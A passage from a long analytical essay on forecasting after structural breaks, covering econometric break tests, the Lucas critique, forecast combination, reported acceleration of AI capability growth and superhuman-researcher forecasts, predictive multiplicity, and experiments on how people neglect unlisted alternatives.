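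The same result counts against the claim that such goals are unpredictable. Reaching the right-hand end had brought a reward in every training level, so someone who studied the levels could have listed it as a likely goal. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the failures became much rarer. We would expect this if goals develop from whatever training rewarded, but it is also consistent with the selection view, on which an agent pursues something that correlated with high scores.

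To tell which view is right, someone would have to predict from the training data alone what a system will pursue in new situations, and then test those predictions. If lifetime learning is the right counterpart of training, most of the predictions should be correct. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the predictions should fail more often as systems become more capable. CoinRun is too simple to settle this, because its designers could easily see the two goals the agent might pursue.

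## How econometrics handles structural breaks

Economists call a lasting change in the parameters of a relation between variables a structural break. Langosco's team could test their agent by moving the coin, but economists can't rerun the Great Depression with a different central bank, so they have to work out from a single history whether a past relation still holds. Since the 1960s they have developed tests to find breaks and methods of forecasting after them.

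### A break at a known date

Suppose a second workshop makes 11, 19, 31, 39 and 50 chairs in its first five years. It then buys a power saw, and makes 69, 91, 109, 131 and 150 in the next five. A forecaster might describe all ten years with one regression:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *e*

Here *y* is output, *t* is the year and *e* is a random error. The regression finds the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of squared errors. The best single line rises by 15.8 chairs a year and has a high R² of 0.97, but separate lines for the two halves, which rise by 9.8 and 20.2 chairs a year, fit far better.

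Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster needs to know whether the improvement could be luck. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed comparing the improvement with the error that remains:

*F* = ((*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*) / ((*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*))

*S* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums around the separate lines. Each line has *k* coefficients, and there are *n* observations. For the workshop *S* is 563.2, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both 3.6, *k* is 2 and *n* is 10:

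*F* = (556/2) / (7.2/6) ≈ 232

If nothing had changed, a value above 5.1 would occur only 5% of the time. The forecaster should therefore abandon the single line, which projects 220 chairs for year 15. Extending the second line gives 251. If the saw wears out and growth returns to its old rate, output reaches only about 199. Chow's test can't help choose between 251 and 199, because both projections include a break after year five.

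### Unknown dates and several breaks

The forecaster in the example knew when the saw arrived. Someone who doesn't know the date can calculate *F* for every possible year and take the largest value, but the largest of many values is often high by chance. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how much higher the threshold has to be to account for this. For a large sample and a regression with two coefficients and no time trend, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9.

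Analysts who use this maximum test usually don't look for breaks in the first and last 15% of the record, because a line can closely fit almost any two or three points. In a record of 31 months, they would miss any break in the last four or five, which are often the months a forecaster cares about most.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks among 100 observations, but they all use the same set of at most 5,050 segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and then find the best combination. Bai and Perron add breaks one at a time and stop when another would reduce the error by no more than chance would explain. Without a stopping rule, the fit would keep improving as breaks were added, even if they captured only noise.

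### Perron and the trend in American output

Perron had already shown how much a single break can matter. Economists then disagreed about whether output and similar series have a stable trend. If they do, a recession pushes output below its path and output later returns. The alternative is a unit root, which in its simplest form means that each year's value is last year's plus a constant and a random shock:

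*y*ₜ = *c* + *y*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

A series with a simple unit root does not tend to return to its earlier path after a shock, so every shock permanently moves the forecast. Suppose a recession leaves output 5% below its earlier path. If 30% of the remaining gap closes each year, output will be only 0.14% below that path after ten years. If output has a simple unit root, the ten-year forecast is still 5% below the path.

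In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long-running American series for a unit root and could not reject one in 13 of them (Stock 1994, *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*). Many economists concluded that these series had no stable trend to return to.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed the trend to change once. If output follows one straight path until 1929, drops, and then follows a parallel path lower down, a single line fitted to the whole record lies below output for years before the crash and above it for years afterwards. The deviations seem never to fade, and an analyst using the standard test mistakes this for a unit root. Perron proved that the mistake persists however much data the analyst has.

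*The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1987), the earlier version of the paper, rejects a unit root for 11 of the 14 series after allowing for a drop in level in 1929. It also rejects a unit root for quarterly output since the Second World War after allowing for slower growth following the 1973 oil shock. It concludes that only these two shocks had persistent effects.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had fixed his break dates in advance, as if they were independent of the data. Economists remember 1929 because output collapsed afterwards, so choosing that date already uses information about the series. Zivot and Andrews instead chose for each series the date most favourable to a broken trend, and raised the threshold for rejecting a unit root to allow for the search. The evidence against a unit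 root became weaker for many series but stronger for several, including industrial production and both real and nominal output.

The postwar result held up less well. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses*, treated the break date as unknown for seven countries and could not reject a unit root in five of them, including the United States. Economists who later allowed two breaks at unknown dates in the long-running series found more evidence against unit roots than Zivot and Andrews had, but less than Perron. In a 1997 paper, Perron estimated the break dates from the data, and most of his earlier rejections of a unit root still held.

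*Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) organizes its survey of this literature around the same distinction, between break dates the analyst imposes and dates the analyst estimates. For a forecaster, the dispute is about how much to trust that a series will return to its trend. Perron made a good case that the standard test was unreliable, but how many series appear to have a stable trend depends on how many breaks the analyst allows and how the dates are chosen.

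### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, even if it has never broken before. This is because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do.

His best-known target was the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

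*u* = 6 − 0.5 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Here *u* is the unemployment rate, *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in percent. If people have always expected 2%, past data fit *u* = 7 − 0.5*π* perfectly. A government that wants 4% unemployment would conclude that it needs 6% inflation. Once inflation has been held at 6% for long enough, people expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 6%.

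The government would have had no warning from a break test on the old data, because expected inflation had never changed in that data. Hanson and Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty, since the speed of human thought had never changed either. Lucas proposed modeling how people make decisions, hoping that their aims would stay the same when policy changed.

How often the Lucas critique matters in practice is less certain. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reported in 1995 that almost none of the articles citing Lucas showed his critique to be empirically important. Governments may rarely change policy enough to shift behaviour much, so the critique matters more for unprecedented policies than for ordinary ones.

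### Forecasting after a break

After a break, it seems natural to discard the older data, but Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that keeping some of it can give better forecasts. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the average of a series that has recently shifted by *δ*. There are *n* observations since the shift, each with a random error of standard deviation *σ*. If the forecaster also uses *m* observations from before it, the expected squared error of the estimate is

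(*mδ*/(*m* + *n*))² + *σ*²/(*m* + *n*)

The older data increase the first term, the bias, and reduce the second, the noise. In the table, *n* is 5 and *σ* is 10.

| Older observations used | Squared error after a shift of 5 | Squared error after a shift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 69 |
| 20 | 20 | 260 |

For the small shift, including three older observations helps and including 20 makes no difference, but for the large shift, including any older data does harm. In practice, forecasters don't know the size of the shift or its exact date, so Pesaran and Timmermann also considered choosing the window that has recently produced the best forecasts, or averaging the forecasts from several windows.

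Michael Clements and David Hendry blame most serious forecast failures on shifts in a series' average level. They suggest correcting for this by adding the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the level has shifted by *d*, the uncorrected forecast has an expected squared error of *d*² + *σ*². The corrected forecast removes *d* but carries over the random part of the latest error, so its expected squared error is 2*σ*². The correction therefore improves accuracy when the shift is larger than *σ*, the typical size of the random error, and worsens it when the shift is smaller.

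It also corrects only the level of a forecast. The International Energy Agency in effect corrected the level of its solar forecasts each year but not the slope, so they stayed too low.

Forecasters can also average several models that respond to breaks differently. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance *σ*² and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the error variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2. Averaging halves the variance when the correlation is zero, but removes only 5% of it when the correlation is 0.9. Forecasts that share a hidden assumption may have highly correlated errors, so averaging a dozen of them may be little more accurate than using one.

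Averaging forecasts has worked well on ordinary data. In the 2018 M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winning method was about 10% more accurate than a plain average of three simple methods.

The gains from modelling breaks explicitly have been smaller. In 1996, James Stock and Mark Watson tested 5,700 relations between pairs of American economic series and found widespread instability, yet models with drifting coefficients had only limited success in improving on models with fixed ones. Tom Boot and Andreas Pick explained part of this in 2020. Many real breaks are so small that allowing for them adds more error to a forecast than it removes. Boot and Pick designed a test of whether allowing for a break would improve the forecast, rather than whether a break had happened, and found that the breaks that matter for forecasting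 are much rarer than the usual tests suggest.

All these methods deal with breaks that have already happened. Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) also allowed for future ones. They treat the length of each past period between breaks, and the coefficients that applied in it, as draws from a common distribution. To forecast, they let new breaks occur at a rate estimated from past breaks and draw new coefficients from the same distribution. Their forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills beat those of a range of other methods.

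If Perron's two breaks were the only ones in about 80 years, the chance of a break is around 2.5% a year, and the chance of at least one in the next 20 years is about 40%. A forecaster who extends the trend since 1973 for another 20 years implicitly assumes that this chance is zero. But two breaks are weak evidence of how often breaks happen, and even weaker evidence of what the next one will be like.

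### Anthropic's rate of progress

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic reports a break in the growth of AI capabilities. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main published measurement is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index Naam used, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

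Zivot and Andrews's objection is relevant here. A confidence interval calculated for a fixed date is too narrow if someone picked the date because the curve bends there. METR's other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This range represents the uncertainty more fairly than the interval around 1.9.

Perron's distinction between a drop in level and a change in slope matters too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the scores of unreleased models, which METR could include, rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user allows for both kinds of break and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches METR's graph quite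 well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later raises the ratio to 1.69.

The difference between the two slopes is modest for a forecaster. Over two years, a slope of 1.9 produces as much progress as 3.8 years at the old rate, and a slope of 1.63 produces as much as 3.3. After a jump with no change in slope, the same two years would add only 2.0.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The blogger Nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), made after METR's report. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar break in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and the slope roughly doubled, then stayed about the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities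 accelerated* also finds an acceleration at about that time in several measures. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the period before October 2025 already includes OpenAI's faster progress, which would explain why the speed-up looks smaller across all developers.

METR, by contrast, guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't easily check the 80% estimate because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes favoured a factor other than AI, and Anthropic redacted that factor as well.

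### Three ways to continue

The cause matters because it affects what happens next. The table expresses future progress in years at the old rate. The current rate is twice the old one, and in the last column it continues to double every year.

| Months from now | Old rate returns | New rate persists | Acceleration continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |

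METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would alone put the middle figure for 24 months anywhere from 2.6 to 6. The last two columns would also be hard to tell apart after six months, because they differ by about three points on AECI, and dprkay infers from METR's graph that two versions of the same model can differ by more than half that.

If Nostalgebraist is right, the new rate should persist, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up its own development, the outcome depends on how AI's help grows. Cotra (2026) tries to work this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

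If the growth of effective compute has doubled while training compute has grown no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the increase. Let *c* be the share of the earlier growth that came from training compute. Algorithms must then be improving

(2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

times as fast as before, which is 2.5 times if *c* is a third and 3 times if it is a half. These match the figures Cotra gives. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, research output grows only as the square root of labour, so algorithms improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take about six to nine times as much labour. Cotra widens this to between four and nine because the speed-up itself is uncertain. She then raises her estimate to about ten, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about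 12.

Cotra's last adjustment affects the forecast because, when ideas keep getting harder to find, a steady rate of progress requires research labour to keep growing, and a faster rate requires it to grow faster. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped getting better at helping them, progress would jump, then slow towards its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. The new rate would persist only if AI's help kept growing at about the right speed, so a straight line through the latest points is as much an assumption as a slowdown or an acceleration. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that the help will grow faster than that. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

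Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against an early return to the old rate. But Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other details, and readers would need them to judge between the columns of the table.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

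Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to forecast dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They took 80% of the acceleration to mean that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

| What the forecaster extends | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
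|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the extra help that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

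The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation. They correspond roughly to the middle column of the earlier table, and the full model corresponds to the last column. None of the five includes a return to the old rate. Lifland and colleagues now all think the event will probably happen in 2027. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

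The five methods use overlapping evidence, much of it from inside one company, so their errors are probably correlated. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, and averaging their forecasts would reduce the error less.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%. The group kept only the runs in which it happened. This is correct if the model's equations are right and an unlikely outcome occurred. An econometrician would also suspect that the equations were wrong, because the rare runs that fit might do so for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. The group looked for faults in the model too, but reached no firm conclusions. When the group also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast date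 moved later, so the February date depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up arrived.

The forecasts are also open to a version of Lucas's critique. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the same post urges companies and governments to slow it. If they follow that advice, the event will come later than forecast even if every trend in the table was real. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, so the slowdown is not a hidden alternative.

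### Choices outside the record

Break tests could help with METR's data. Someone with all the scores could search for the date of a break, compare a jump with a change in slope, and raise the threshold for detecting a break to account for the search. But the analyst has to specify the relation first, and the tests can only detect changes in it that already appear in the data. They don't list the ways someone might apply the relation to the future.

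To use AECI to predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, for example, a forecaster has to decide how well scores on well-specified tasks represent research, which METR calls uncertain, and how good an AI must be before a company would do without people. Two forecasters who agree on the date and size of every break in AECI could still predict different years if they answer these questions differently. Even the model of Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, which allows for future breaks, only draws new values for coefficients already in the equation.

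## Kinds of hidden choice and how to count projections

A break test can show that a growth rate has changed, but someone must first decide what to measure, what to plot it against and which level matters. The table sorts these choices into six kinds. The measured quantity is what the forecaster puts on the vertical axis, and the range of validity is the set of conditions under which the relation should keep holding.

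| Kind of choice | Where it was open | Did the forecaster state it? | Did it matter later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving variable | Moore's law: calendar time or cumulative production | Rarely | In wartime arms production, yes; for chips, not yet |
| Measured quantity | Moore's law: clock speed or transistors. Scaling laws: loss or abilities | For scaling laws, yes; for chips, "computing power" could mean either | Yes, in both |
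| Functional form | Solar power: flat or rising. Time horizons: exponential, S-curve or accelerating | For time horizons, yes; the solar scenarios were all too low | Yes, in both |
| Range of validity | Scaling laws: other training practices. Biological anchors: from image classifiers to frontier AI | Cotra did; Kaplan's team did only in part | Yes, in both |
| Threshold | Moravec: a $10 million computer or a $1,000 one. Biological anchors: 10^28 to 10^41 operations. Time horizons: 50% or 80% success | Yes, in all three | The supercomputer came without human-level AI; the others are still open |
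| Correspondence | Evolution: training as natural selection, as a lifetime's learning or as breeding | Mostly by critics | Still open |

Some choices belong to two kinds at once. Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and Epoch AI notes that this question has no obvious single interpretation. Each of her six anchors therefore matches AI training to something in biology, and each match sets its own threshold.

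Forecasters have also gone wrong on choices they stated. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra warned about the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

New data can quickly settle which curve to use, as with Ge and colleagues' ceiling on time horizons, but Cotra's growth rates took about five years to check. Testing a driving variable can mean waiting for an event, such as a war, that separates the variable's effect from the passage of time. A threshold remains uncertain until the predicted event happens, though it can be found too low if a machine passes it and the event doesn't happen.

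Correspondences can take even longer to rule out, because an analogy seldom gives a number and a date that someone could check. A reviewer may rule out a poor curve within months, but people have been arguing over the evolutionary precedent since 2008.

### Counting answers

One way a reviewer can count projections is to start with a question, a period and a tolerance, and include only forward applications that fit the record and have a stated reason. The reviewer then groups the applications that give the same answer and counts the groups.

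Suppose a reviewer accepts Cotra's abstraction that transformative AI arrives once effective compute reaches some required level. Effective compute was about 10^23 operations in 2020, and the required level might be 9, 12 or 15 orders of magnitude higher. A gap of 15 matches her long-horizon anchor, 12 is close to her medium-horizon anchor, and 9 lies between the short-horizon and genome anchors. Effective compute might grow 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander says she expected, or 10.7-fold, the rate Epoch AI later found. The earlier formula for closing a gap at constant growth gives these dates.

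| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 12 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 15 | 2047 | 2035 (2034.6) |

These six dates give different counts for different questions.

| Question | Number of answers | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2050? | 1 | Nothing |
| Before 2035? | 2 | Growth |
| Before 2033? | 2 | Growth and the gap |
| When, to within ten years? | 2 | Growth and the gap |
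| When, to within four years? | 4 | Growth and the gap |
| When, to the nearest year? | 6 | Growth and the gap |

Within this range, the choice of anchor doesn't affect the answer for 2035. All three dates at the faster rate fall before the start of 2035, and all three at the slower rate fall after it. For 2033, the choice of anchor also matters, but only if growth is fast. A yes-or-no question has at most two answers, so counting them is of little use unless the reviewer also names the choices that decide between them.

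More applications do not always produce more answers. If another forecaster thinks 3.6-fold growth is too optimistic and prefers 2.5-fold, that adds three dates, about 2043, 2050 and 2058, for a total of nine. The question about 2035 still has two answers, and which one you get still depends on the assumed growth. But the question about 2050, which had one answer, now has two.

A tolerance can make the grouping ambiguous. If dates within four years of each other count as the same, 2032 matches both 2029 and 2035, but those two don't match each other. The reviewer can avoid this problem by counting the largest set of dates that are all more than four years apart, here 2029, 2035, 2042 and 2047. Mathematicians call the size of this set a packing number.

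Every row of the table of questions uses the same abstraction and the same six applications, but the count ranges from one to six. So asking how many projections an abstraction permits makes sense only if the question they are meant to answer is specified. The count also isn't a probability, since half of the dates fall before 2035 only because the reviewer chose these gaps and rates.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

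Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with trained models and have developed several ways to measure it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind kept back from training). These models may still behave very differently when conditions change.

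Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infectious people *I* changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *β* × *I* × *S*/*N* − *I*/*D*

where *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *N* is the population, *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early on almost everyone can still catch it, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. The early record reveals only this difference. D'Amour's team found pairs of values that fitted the same early data identically and predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

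We can see why from the formula for the largest share of the population that is infectious at once:

1 − (1 + ln(*βD*))/(*βD*)

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A *β* of 0.3 with a *D* of ten days gives this growth, and so does a *β* of 1.2 with a *D* of one day. Infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and 1.5% with the second. More precise early case counts would not distinguish the two pairs, so epidemiologists narrow the choice with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

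Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly the same accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives two measures of how much this affects individual people. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model predicts differently from the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the chosen one.

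In COMPAS, a dataset on whether American defendants reoffended, one model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

Both measures also apply to forecasts. For example, the chosen projection might be the 2042 date, and the questions might be whether transformative AI will arrive before 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. At least one of the other five projections contradicts the chosen one on every question except the last, so ambiguity is four out of five. The 2029 projection changes three answers, and no other projection changes more, so discrepancy is three out of five. Ambiguity is higher because it also includes the 2045 question, where the 2047 projection changes the answer but the 2029 projection doesn't.

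### Many models, few answers

A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform within some tolerance of the best. It is named after the Rashomon effect, which Mlodozeniec and Frei found in scaling laws. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list a complete Rashomon set for small decision trees, which predict through a short series of yes-or-no questions. With ten yes-or-no facts about each case and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. Their program builds trees step by step and abandons a partial tree once even its best possible completion would be too inaccurate.

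The remaining set is often small enough to store, though for COMPAS, with a tolerance of 15%, it held 10^12 trees. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a later method, PRAXIS, that finds more of the set than earlier approximations and runs orders of magnitude faster than a complete listing. A reviewer of forecasts can't list the alternatives this way, because nobody can write down in advance every growth law, driving variable and analogy that a forecaster might have reason to use.

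Many different models may still produce few distinct predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to judge whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 replacement models with similar accuracy but very different formulas. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

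The other 30% or so can be compared with the 44% for COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement was high partly because they also required their models to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and to make errors at similar rates across groups. Requiring a stated reason for each forward application may likewise remove many of the odd applications. But Singh and Castillo's 78 models are a sample, while Marx and colleagues searched the whole set for the most contrary model, so some of the difference between the two figures may come from the search.

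The question also matters for trained forecasting models. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained models of 19 designs on 11 datasets and kept those within 5% of the best score. For Spanish electricity prices they kept 208 models, which all predicted the same pattern of highs and lows over the coming day. But 98 predicted a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one. The models therefore give one answer to a factory manager who wants to know when in the day power will be cheapest, but two to a trader betting on tomorrow's price.

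Albini and colleagues also found that the average gap between two forecasts is a poor indicator of whether they agree on the direction of change. Two projections can stay close at every date while one rises and the other falls. A reviewer who checks only that the numbers are close hasn't shown that the projections are equivalent for someone who wants to know whether growth will continue.

### Who decides what is admissible

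A critic could object that the count depends on which applications the reviewer includes, so it only replaces the forecaster's judgement with the reviewer's. Studies of machine learning support much of this objection. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that most formal definitions of multiplicity fix the type of model or the prepared data in advance, so they leave out choices that developers made earlier. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) likewise finds that a comparison has to include different data choices as well as different models to reveal the conflicts that matter.

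The tolerance for accuracy also has a large effect on the number of models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for a large number of records *N*, the size of the Rashomon set is roughly *B*^*N*, where *B* rises with the tolerance. With 1,000 records, raising *B* from 1.01 to 1.02 increases the set from about 21,000 models to about 400 million. This is a good reason not to report the number of models. A count of answers is less affected, because a yes-or-no question has at most two answers however many models there are.

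A statistical test can make the tolerance less arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) accepts every model whose accuracy the test cannot distinguish from the best model's, and concludes that choosing the top scorer among them is arbitrary. This works less well for forecasts, because their records are often short. Ge and colleagues had only 15 models' time horizons to fit, and a test on so few points would exclude very little. The reviewer would then have to rely mostly on the reasons for each application, which cannot be assessed with a statistical test.

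Marx and colleagues calculate their measures for every tolerance and plot the results instead of choosing a single tolerance. Readers can then see whether a small change in the tolerance would change the conclusion. A reviewer can do the same with the growth rates in the example, where the choice of what to admit matters.

Nobody in 2020 could have cited Epoch AI's figure of 10.7, because it relies on later data. But training computation had been doubling about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, and Hernandez and Brown had measured a gain of about 1.7-fold a year from algorithms. Multiplying these gives 6.8-fold growth a year and dates of about 2031, 2034 and 2038. With this rate instead of 10.7, whether transformative AI is projected to arrive before 2035 also depends on the size of the gap, because the largest gap gives the 2038 date.

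So two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the anchors matter for that question, but they could trace the disagreement to one growth rate and look for evidence about it. Both would have found that the answer could be yes, which a forecaster who considered only 3.6-fold growth would have missed.

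## Do people notice missing alternatives?

A reviewer can count only projections that someone has thought of. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people notice when a list of possibilities leaves out important ones, and whether making people think of more possibilities improves their judgement.

### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the best-known experiment, which the three had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and college students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each.

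One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

| Share of failures (%) | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
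| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 points on the full tree. All 39 should have moved to "all other problems", but only about six did, and the rest went to the causes still listed. When the researchers repeated the experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

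Slovic and colleagues then gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students on the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues understate the difference when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to missing branches as lay people. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of pruned trees, also finds that people who know more about the subject are less biased but still don't adjust fully.

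Engineers have made similar omissions in real systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for supposedly independent safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage rose. An engineer could have calculated each levee's strength correctly and still missed this increase in damage, because it depended on how people would respond.

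### Why "other" stays too small

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*P* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

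Breaking a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. "Death by accident" brings less to mind than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident".

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69% on the long one. In the formula, this means that naming the three diagnoses more than doubled the support for everything other than the original two, from even odds to about 2.2 to 1.

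The effect can also make probabilities add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier's team described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced doctors and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. When the only two outcomes were surviving the hospital stay and dying during it, medical students' average answers totaled 99%. The excess therefore came from leaving several alternatives unnamed, not from merely asking about an outcome.

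Unpacking the alternatives also affected decisions. When a description of a patient with fever and headache mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of students ordered a brain scan. When it mentioned four other conditions as well, 32% did.

Researchers still disagree about why people underestimate what is missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the car result: people might fail to think of the missing causes, file them under the wrong branch, or assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. They found evidence for the first, some for the second, and none for the third.

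Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that such explanations cannot fully account for how judgements depend on the list. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Leading experts in decision analysis did this too, though the bias was smaller among people who knew the subject. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related experiments, supports the general effect but finds that it varies more with context than expected.

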